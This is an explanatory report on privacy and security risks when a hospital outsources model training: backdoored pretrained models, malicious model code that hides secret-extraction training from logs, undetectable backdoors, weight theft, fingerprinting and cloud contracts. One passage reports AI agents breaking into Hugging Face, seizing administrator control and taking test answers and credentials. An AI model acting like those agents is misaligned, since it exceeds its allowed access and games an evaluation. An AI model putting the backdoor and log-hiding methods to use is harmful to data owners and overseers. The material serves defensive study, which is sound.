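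*TabPATE* (2026) reports a similar effect when a model learns from a table of examples in its prompt instead of through training. Twenty mislabelled copies raised the average membership inference score from 0.73 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A provider that can read the X-rays gains little from poisoning. Poisoning matters more when several hospitals train a joint model under encryption to keep their patients' records hidden from one another. The encryption protects the records but doesn't prevent a hospital from contributing poisoned images. Differential privacy still helps, because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

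### Pretrained models that capture fine-tuning data

When a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model, whoever supplied that model has had a chance to tamper with it beforehand.

Two papers called *Privacy Backdoors* appeared in April 2024. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) altered pretrained models so that membership inference worked much better on the data that customers later used for fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights so that an attacker could reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples. Their attack also extracted nearly as much information as is theoretically possible from models trained with differential privacy. A weak privacy guarantee that seems adequate against ordinary attacks is therefore unsafe if the starting model came from an attacker.

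*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that begins before a model is released. The attacker trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, word for word, a question from its training data that starts with a given word. This behavior persists after a customer fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers, so the attacker only needs to query the finished chatbot to extract the customer's questions. The opening words are easy to guess, since 50,000 examples in one public dataset began with only 797 different words.

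In realistic tests, the attack recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 fine-tuning questions exactly, and up to 94.9 per cent when the attacker knew their opening words. Neither longer fine-tuning nor differential privacy stopped the attack without making the model much less useful. The attack relies on a default setting in several training tools that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone would probably remove most of the risk, but developers have to know to change the setting.

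Some models also come with their own code, which customers must run to load them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, require this. They wrote malicious model code and tested it for the case where a customer trains with their own scripts on a machine with no network connection.

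The code watches the data for patterns typical of passwords, phone numbers and identity numbers. When it finds one, it assigns it a number and trains the model to reveal it in reply to a query containing that number. Each reply includes a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from an invented one. To keep the extra training out of the logs, the code reports

reported error = normal error + (extra error − frozen copy of extra error).

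The bracket always equals zero, so the reported figure includes only the normal error. But the program treats the frozen copy as a constant when it computes gradients, so the extra error still changes the weights. In its standard setting, a language model with 3 billion weights, the attack recovered more than 98 per cent of the secrets exactly.

### Backdoors that change the answers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger known only to the attacker. The attacks on fine-tuning data use backdoors to extract secrets, but most research is about backdoors that cause wrong answers. That research also matters for privacy because it addresses whether customers can detect tampering by examining the model they get back.

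*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who outsources training to a malicious provider. The provider returns a network that does very well on the customer's test images but fails on inputs the provider has chosen. One such network identified American road signs correctly, but mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed limit signs. A hospital's network could similarly classify any X-ray that has a certain faint mark as normal.

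Researchers have since developed many ways to detect backdoors and to evade detection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave two main backdoor constructions and proved that detection is sometimes impossible in practice.

The first works on any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and changes the answer if it does. Only someone with the secret key can make such a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, a customer who can only query the model cannot find any input on which its answer differs from the original model's. A customer with the weights may find the component easily, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

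The second holds even if the customer has the weights and the training data, but it covers only simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed while training adjusts the later layers. The attacker trains honestly on the customer's data but chooses the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Telling them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem related to lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A version for another kind of simple network relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which here means finding a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables.

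The hospital's ResNet-50 meets none of these conditions, since training changes all its layers. Three papers from 2026 try to close the gap.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues planted backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, including ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The proof of undetectability assumes that sparse PCA is hard, and it compares the tampered model with a copy of the original to which the attacker has added random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that normal training would not produce such a copy. Eggen's group has its own method, which changes only the last layer and also works on biomedical images. They conjecture that it is undetectable but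 do not prove it.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Anyone without the secret key can find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. The paper's own backdoor does give an advantage, and no amount of computing can reliably detect it. It works on deep networks, but only if the first layer is random and frozen and the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Unlike the earlier backdoors, it makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

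*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on backdoors that an attacker plants only by choosing the labels of training examples. The training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those labels, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger could learn it the same way. This is reassuring about someone who only contributes data, though the defender still has to obtain the examples. It offers little reassurance about a malicious provider, which can also change the weights or the random starting values.

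*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a customer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor with queries alone, without finding it first. The method depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, and there is no obvious reason to expect pneumonia diagnoses to have one.

### What a customer can check

The most useful precaution is to control what goes into the run. Song and colleagues advise customers to demand to see the code and understand it, but they warn that an inspector could easily mistake a malicious term for an ordinary regulariser. The hospital would be safer writing a short training program itself, using widely reviewed libraries, and avoiding models that require their own code. It should also generate the random starting weights, because the second construction of 2022 tampers only with those. This also blocks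 the brain-scan attack, which hides its images in the starting weights.

Rounding the weights before publishing the model takes little computation and removes data stored in their last bits. It does not remove data stored in the signs of the weights, in memorised labels or in the codes used by Thellier and colleagues. Publishing only the model's answers, not its weights, blocks every method except those that work through queries.

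If the run takes place on someone else's machine, the hospital also needs to know that the provider ran the program it was given. *ReplayAudit* (2026) points out that an accurate model and a plausible record of falling error do not prove this. One way to check is to repeat part of the run. The provider saves checkpoints and a record of each step, and the customer picks some steps at random, recomputes them from the saved weights and compares the results. In *ReplayAudit*, the provider must commit to its records before it learns which steps the customer will pick, so it cannot alter only the records for those steps.

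If the provider tampered with a fraction f of the steps, checking k random steps catches at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If the provider tampers with 1 per cent of training steps and the customer checks 300, the customer has about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If the provider alters only one step in 10,000, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. Checking steps would not reveal overwriting of the last bits of the weights, which happens after training, so the customer must also compare the delivered model with the last saved checkpoint and always replay the final steps.

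GPUs also give slightly different results each time they repeat a calculation, so the comparison has to allow small differences. *OVIG* (2026) uses experiments to set how large these differences can be. An attacker could hide a little data within this limit, which is a reason to round the weights as well.

The hospital has no GPUs, so to replay training steps it would have to rent them from a second provider, which would then see some of the X-rays too. Cryptographic proofs avoid this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that lets the provider prove that each update followed the agreed procedure and used the agreed data. The customer can check the proof without repeating the training. According to *OVIG*, such proofs still take too much computation for routine training of large models. Attestation, a signed report from the chip on what software is running, takes less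 computation but requires special hardware.

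## Copying and misusing the trained model

A provider can profit from a training job without tampering with it, by copying the finished model. Copying the model file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn that a second copy exists.

### Why the weights are easy to take

An earlier example was a language model with 70 billion weights, whose size a provider could work out from its 140 GB file. Suppose the provider copies that file over a network link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre. A byte is 8 bits, so the copy takes

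140 × 8 ÷ 10 = 112 seconds,

or just under two minutes. The hospital's 100 MB network would take less than a tenth of a second. The largest models run to terabytes, and 2 TB would take about 27 minutes.

The weights in these files can be expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. A cloud provider already has both, since it owns the GPUs and ran the training code.

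The architecture is in one sense easier to steal than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it, but it is not a working model without them. RAND also expects the size of the largest models to make theft easier to spot or prevent. That is true of an intruder, who has to send the file out of the building. For this reason, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, limits how much data can leave its systems. At a limit of 100 megabits per second, a 140 GB model would take about three hours to send out and a 2 TB model nearly two days, which gives someone time to notice. The limit would not stop a provider that can copy the file from its own disks, and it wouldn't help the hospital, whose whole model could be sent out in eight seconds.

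### What a thief can do with the weights

The obvious use of a stolen model is to run it or sell access to it. Nanos and colleagues note that a growing number of GPU clouds already sell answers from language models on the same machines they rent out, so these companies have the customers and software to earn money from a stolen model.

A thief can also adapt the model. A competitor could fine-tune the hospital's network on a few thousand X-rays of another lung disease for much less than it would cost to train a new one, and the hospital might not recognise the adapted model.

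Stolen weights also come without the safeguards that the owner runs as separate programs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's document, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 ships with broader filters that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole the file would get the model without those filters, and Anthropic could not close their account. A thief can often remove the safeguards that are in the weights, such as trained refusals, with a little fine-tuning. Open-weight models already have this problem, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* covers.

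An attacker may want the weights only to prepare an attack on the owner's product. With white-box access, a program can calculate which tiny changes to an X-ray would change the model's answer from "pneumonia" to "normal". The attacker can test thousands of variations privately on the copied model and send the hospital's live system only the one that works.

Finally, a thief can try to extract training data from the model, using the methods already described. The hospital cannot recall the stolen copy, so the copy remains exposed to any better attack that someone invents later.

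A developer can also imitate a model without copying its weights, by sending many questions to its public interface and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. The new model only approximates the original, and the developer has to pay for training. The original model's owner also has a log of the questions. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based companies had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

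Anthropic tries to prevent distillation by showing users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, though it describes its defences as "not yet highly robust". It also expects that as better defences make imitation harder, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking an employee out of a password, or finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. Others include bribery, planting a job candidate, and an armed break-in. A USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device sells for $180. RAND found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of these methods in real attacks.

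Most of the list describes how an outsider can gain the physical access to the machines and administrator rights on the network that a cloud provider already has. RAND includes vendors with access to information, but it wrote its recommendations mainly for AI companies guarding against outsiders and their own staff.

RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop.

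| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's guarded data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
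| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

At SL1, RAND counts renting cloud servers as a protection. A hospital that keeps its model on an old server in a cupboard would probably make it safer by moving it to a large cloud. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Protection against a curious technician starts only at SL3. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, so an ordinary customer who wants to keep out the provider itself needs a measure that RAND recommends against foreign intelligence services.

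The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. Work on an SL5 standard has since begun with buildings, hardware and staffing, because organisations must plan these years ahead.

### How AI companies measure up

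Companies have adopted the idea of guarding weights in proportion to the danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements that 12 developers' policies share. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the latest version of Anthropic's policy, reports that Anthropic now recommends SL4 for the industry.

Two estimates of actual security, neither based on an audit, are lower. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from June 2026, put them at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does so through its network, while SL4 requires limits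 in hardware.

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers theft of model weights by criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or by states using previously unknown flaws. It says no leading AI developer can yet stop such attackers. The report lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, but the public version withholds caveats on six of them.

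These ratings describe the AI companies, whose weights may also be stored on other companies' machines. A developer at SL3 does not have SL3 protection at a GPU cloud that runs two-year-old software, as one provider in the SemiAnalysis audit did. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent partly because new computing capacity comes from providers "at uneven security maturity".

### Thefts on record

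There appears to be no public record of a cloud provider stealing a customer's weights. RAND counts one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights leaked permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the weights leaked through people who had received them with the developer's permission.

*Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a US court convicted an engineer of stealing thousands of confidential AI documents to support a start-up based in China. A hacker also reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 (*Closing the AI Security Gap*). In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for about two weeks. Anthropic says they could send the model questions but never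 reached its weights.

In July 2026, AI agents running in OpenAI's research environment broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with no human attacker involved, and gained administrator control of several of its clusters. Hugging Face detected them four days after the attack began. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, which they took along with login credentials. Nanos and colleagues do not mention any stolen weights, but with that much control of a site that stores other people's models, the agents would have been well placed to take some.

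No provider is known to have stolen a customer's model, but this is only modest evidence that none has. RAND notes that the most advanced intrusions usually last for years before anyone discovers them, and government experts told its researchers that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. Theft by a provider would be even easier to hide, because customers cannot see what happens on the host machine or its disks.

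### Renting from a rival

A cloud provider has more reason to steal a customer's model if it builds competing models. Claude runs in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three are on METR's list of companies with safety policies for their own advanced models. According to Nanos and colleagues, these three were themselves renting GPUs from neoclouds in August 2026, as were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. The leading laboratories among these seven companies generally give the neocloud's operators only read access to their systems.

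In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The RSP, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that a model is at most as secure as the provider that hosts it, because if a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered the theft of a model, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs afterwards.

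Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies the same protections in every cloud, without exception. He could not discuss particular partners, so outsiders cannot check his claim. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the policy did not cover the scenario because a May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders.

That led to an argument about who is an insider. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access, and thought Karnofsky's reading would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000 by including data centre staff. Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic, and agreed to press for clearer wording. The distinction matters because a technician with a key to the building may be able to reach the machine that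 holds the weights without having authorised access to them.

Would a rival take the risk? Habryka guessed a 6 per cent chance that one of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. He imagined a company with 30 per cent of its value riding on having the best model. Stealing a competitor's weights would make that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught would be 10 per cent. Then

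expected gain = 10% × 30% = 3% of the company's value

expected loss = 10% × (loss if caught).

The expected gain and loss from stealing a model are equal when exposure costs 30 per cent of the company's value. The scandal might well cost a cloud company that much, since its other customers would have reason to leave. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that this is not an ordinary business calculation, because the executives could go to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, where managers cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks, but he agreed that theft was not worth the risk at the time. A small provider with little reputation to lose might decide differently.

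The hospital has less to fear from the copying or misuse of its model. A large cloud company, even one that sells medical software, would gain too little from a pneumonia classifier to risk a scandal. If the model were copied, the consequences would be more serious for the patients whose X-rays it was trained on than for the hospital.

### Proving ownership after a theft

If a suspected copy of a model appears on the market, its seller will probably offer only its answers, not its weights. Owners can prepare for this by giving their model a fingerprint, a hidden feature that they can later test for with queries. The term overlaps with "watermark", a hidden signal that an owner puts into a model's weights or output. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes invasive fingerprints, which change the model, from intrinsic ones, which rely on properties it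 already has.

A simple invasive fingerprint is a harmless backdoor. The hospital could create 100 meaningless images, give each one of two labels at random, and train its network to memorise them. An unrelated model would match about 50 of the labels by luck. If fine-tuning erased half of what a stolen copy had memorised, the copy would still match about 75. An unrelated model has about a 3 in 10 million chance of matching that many or more, so the hospital would still have strong evidence. The hospital should deposit the images and labels with a third party before releasing the model. Otherwise a thief could invent a fingerprint and claim to be the owner.

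Fine-tuning is the main threat to these marks because anyone who adapts a stolen model will damage them, even unintentionally. *iSeal* (2025) fine-tuned fingerprinted language models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and then tested the fingerprints. In one set of results, a method labelled "vanilla" drew the expected response only 54 to 64 per cent of the time. *iSeal*'s own method requires a secret key to trigger the fingerprint, which makes the fingerprint harder for a thief to find and remove.

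*EverTracer* (2025) uses membership inference to help a model's owner detect copies. The owner fine-tunes the model on chosen passages, then compares the probability a suspect model gives each passage with the probability it gives slightly reworded versions. A model that memorised a passage should give the original a noticeably higher probability. The paper reports that this signal survives fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights) and merging with other models. The test needs the suspect model's word probabilities, which a seller may not reveal. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) concerns checks that need only black-box access.

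The strongest results come from *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), whose method, PROSE, teaches a model to answer questions on a chosen subject in a recognisable way, which serves as a fingerprint. Three fingerprinted models were each tested under 19 conditions, including fine-tuning and deliberate attacks, and PROSE detected the fingerprint all 57 times. In a separate test on one model with 3 billion weights, it also detected the fingerprint after fine-tuning on each of four datasets. The evidence on false accusations is much thinner, because only three unmarked models were tested. PROSE flagged none of them, but a method that wrongly flagged half of all unmarked models would pass that test one time in eight.

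PROSE may survive distillation if the imitator's questions happen to touch the chosen subject. This helps an owner catch imitators, but it makes the fingerprint weaker proof of theft, because a match could mean that the suspect copied either the weights or only the answers.

None of these methods works well against the provider that trained the model. If the hospital adds the fingerprint after training, the provider may still have an earlier checkpoint without it. If the hospital puts the secret images into the training set, the provider can see them and knows what to remove. The hospital could instead use real X-rays with deliberately wrong labels, which look like ordinary mistakes, but that could teach a medical model something false. And if the provider used its copy only for its own research, the hospital would have no chance to query it.

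## What contracts and the law forbid

Customers can rarely tell whether a provider has opened their data or copied their model. Most therefore rely on the promises in their contracts and the duties that privacy laws impose on providers, all of which have exceptions.

### What four providers promise

AWS and Google Cloud are two of the largest general clouds, CoreWeave mainly rents out GPUs, and OpenAI fine-tunes its own models on data that customers upload.

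The firmest promise is in AWS's service terms of May 2026, which make its claim that staff cannot read what a customer runs on a Nitro machine a contractual commitment. If the claim proved false, the customer could sue for breach of contract. The clause covers the machines and the encrypted disks attached to them, but the hospital's X-rays and checkpoints are in S3 most of the time. AWS does not name S3 among the services it designed to give staff no access. More generally, AWS prohibits remote access to customer data unless the customer asks for it, or AWS needs it to prevent fraud and abuse or to comply with the law.

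Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* allows its employees and subcontractors to access customer data only as strictly necessary to follow the customer's instructions, which include running, securing and monitoring the service.

In its *Terms of Service*, last changed in June 2022, CoreWeave reserves the right to "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" for several purposes, including fixing technical problems and enforcing the terms. Its *Data Processing Addendum*, which applies when a privacy law does, limits the company to the customer's documented instructions, but defines those instructions as the addendum itself plus the terms of service. The addendum may therefore allow whatever the terms of service allow.

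With fine-tuning, the customer's files stay on the provider's systems by design. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company does not train its own models on data sent through its programming interface (API) unless the customer opts in. Some customers can also get zero data retention, which means OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers, but it does not cover fine-tuning. According to a notice quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI closed the fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can start jobs only until 6 January 2027. A hospital could instead adapt a model on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS promises the customer exclusive use of the adapted model and says it will access that model only to run the service or obey the law.

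| Provider | Reasons for opening customer data | Records | How long data stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | None on Nitro machines; elsewhere a customer's request, fraud and abuse, or the law | AWS logs staff actions; customers see what support staff do through special roles | After an account closes, as each service's documentation sets out |
| Google Cloud | The customer's instructions, security reviews, outages, or the law | Customers see an entry for each staff access on supported services | Up to 180 days after the customer deletes it |
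| CoreWeave | Support, technical faults, security, enforcing its terms, safety, or the law | Customers can ask for certificates and audit summaries, and send questions once a year | Up to 180 days after the customer deletes it |
| OpenAI fine-tuning | Mainly checks for abuse, or the law | OpenAI logs customers' prompts and answers to detect abuse | Logs for up to 30 days; files and jobs until the customer deletes them |

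Google's log gives customers the most detail. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, each entry gives the time, the file or machine accessed, the reason, and the employee's country and job type. If the job title is "Support Agent", an AI system opened the data and the country is blank. Customers can also require Google to ask before each access, although Google can approve its own access in an emergency.

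The log has limits as evidence. An entry marked as a data read means the employee had permission to see customer data, but Google Cloud warns that it does not confirm they saw any. Google also writes the log, so customers have to trust that it is complete.

### What the promises leave out

Providers protect "customer content" as defined in their contracts. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* exclude resource names, descriptive tags and access rules from that definition. The name of a storage bucket or training job therefore gets less protection than the training data, and AWS advises customers to put nothing sensitive there. AWS may also use readings such as processor load, data transfer and disk activity to improve its services, and an observer can estimate the size of a model or dataset from such readings. AWS promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data tied to the customer's account,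 to compete with the customer's products, which matters to companies that train on a rival's machines.

AWS also says that it uses no content without the customer's agreement, but customers agree to some uses by accepting the terms. Suppose the hospital used Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, to find and remove photographs with faces from a dataset. Unless the hospital had opted out, AWS could keep those photographs to improve Rekognition and could store them in another region. The measurements that Rekognition takes of each face have separate protection. The clause that lets AWS keep content does not cover SageMaker training.

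### Controllers, processors and sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, divides duties between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A European hospital that rents GPUs is the controller, and its cloud company is the processor.

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it requires a written contract. The processor must follow documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, get permission before using subcontractors, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. This is why the providers' data agreements are so similar. If a cloud company used the X-rays to train its own diagnostic model, it would count as a controller for that purpose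 under Article 28 and would need its own legal grounds.

Customers' right to audit a cloud provider is limited in practice. Google Cloud offers customers reports from its own outside auditor and allows them to conduct an audit only where privacy law requires one. It may charge for the audit and reject the customer's choice of auditor. CoreWeave answers customers' written questions at most once a year.

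Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of especially sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or scientific research. It covers health, genetic data, race or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. A hospital therefore needs an exception before it trains a model on X-rays. A photograph of a face counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with software that can identify the person, such as face recognition. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly can also fall under Article 9, so a large collection of ordinary photographs may contain sensitive data that its owner never meant to collect.

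European law shifted in September 2025, when the Court of Justice ruled that records with names replaced by codes are personal data only for holders who could reasonably identify the people. A hospital that kept the key to its codes would still hold personal data, while its cloud provider might not. A provider that trains models for several hospitals would have a harder time arguing that it holds no personal data, since it might be able to match scans of the same patient.

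In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR, along with an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite efforts to remove it. The EU's privacy regulators objected to the new definition of personal data in February 2026, arguing that it went further than the court had.

### When the model itself is personal data

If the hospital deletes its X-rays but leaves the model in the provider's storage, its GDPR duties may continue. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024.

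The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it and of someone obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should also look at how the developer chose and reduced the data, and whether the model withstands known attacks, including membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction.

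Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, had argued in July 2024 that a language model stores patterns between fragments of words and contains no personal data, even if its answers sometimes do. On that view, a company that only stores a model is not processing personal data. The Board's approach fits the experimental evidence better, since attackers have recovered training data from some models but failed with others.

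The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant", so each developer has to argue that the risk from its own model is low enough. A classifier trained on ten patients with a rare disease would probably fail the test, because reconstruction works well on such small datasets. The pneumonia network is harder to judge, since the known attacks would probably expose only a few of its patients. If a regulator decided that the network contained personal data, every checkpoint in the provider's storage would need the same protection as the X-rays.

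### Patient data in the United States

American hospitals fall under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A cloud company that stores or processes patient data for a hospital is a "business associate". It must sign an agreement limiting how it uses the data, and it is directly answerable to the US health department. The department's 2016 guidance on cloud computing applies these rules even to a company that holds only encrypted files and has no key. That year, Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle an investigation that found, among other failings, that it had stored records of more than 3,000 patients with a cloud company without such an agreement.

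The large clouds routinely sign these agreements. CoreWeave refers to one in a negotiated customer contract filed with the US securities regulator. OpenAI signs them too, but only for certain functions, so a hospital has to check that they cover the function it plans to use. These documents can also expand a provider's rights. Customers subject to HIPAA who use Amazon Connect Health, a service for medical offices, must sign an extra addendum before AWS may remove identifying details from their patients' data and use the rest to improve the product.

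HIPAA does not cover data that a hospital has properly de-identified. One accepted method is to remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, dates more exact than the year, and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". The rule does not specify whether a head scan is a comparable image, though software can turn one into a recognisable face. If a hospital decided that head scans were not comparable images, it could send them to its cloud provider without any of HIPAA's limits.

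A proposal published by the health department in January 2025 would require encryption in storage and in transit, with few exceptions. Business associates would also have to confirm in writing every year that their technical safeguards are in place. Neither measure concerns data in use.

### Orders from governments and courts

Every provider makes an exception for legal orders. AWS says it will first try to redirect a government to the customer, object to orders that are too broad, and notify the customer unless the law forbids it. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes a similar policy of redirecting governments to the customer, and Google's log can list a legal demand as a reason for access.

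The US CLOUD Act of 2018, which settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. Investigators still need a warrant or another suitable order. A provider can challenge an order that conflicts with the law of certain countries that have signed agreements with the United States, but the EU as a whole has not signed one. The Act does not require a provider to decrypt files for which it has no key.

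Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A US company that holds European X-rays could therefore have to break one law to obey the other. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

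A second European law, the Data Act, has required cloud companies since September 2025 to prevent foreign governments from gaining unlawful access to non-personal data held in the EU. If a model counts as anonymous, this law would presumably cover its weights. Cloudflare's *Data Act Addendum (EU Data Act)* extends the company's existing procedure for personal data to non-personal data. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* applies to orders from European customers since September 2025.

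AWS also offers a separate European Sovereign Cloud with its own contract terms. But Amazon still owns it, and a US court might decide that Amazon controls the data stored there.

Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let a prosecutor in one member state order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The rules apply to any provider serving the EU, wherever it keeps the data.

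A court order in a private lawsuit can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep, until late September, model output that it would normally have erased. According to OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands*, the company removes API data from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data longer. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to keep.

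### Two disputes in 2026

In September 2026, Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed how long it keeps customers' data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Nvidia used its own models for sensitive work, while Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. According to Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, some large users now consider it vital to have zero data retention and servers cut off from the internet.

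Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to keep and review what customers send to certain models and what the models answer, even if it has promised them zero data retention. The stated purpose is safety. The terms separately allow training on the data of customers who turn on a "Development Partner Mode". The argument for keeping data is that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as an attack disguised as a series of routine questions. OpenAI accepts that argument in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), but proposes having automated systems review stored content that only the customer can decrypt. These systems would send OpenAI staff only the type and severity of any problem.

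Both companies compete for the same customers, and OpenAI's offer also has exceptions. After giving written notice, OpenAI can retain particular customers' flagged content and have people read it when it needs to investigate severe risks.

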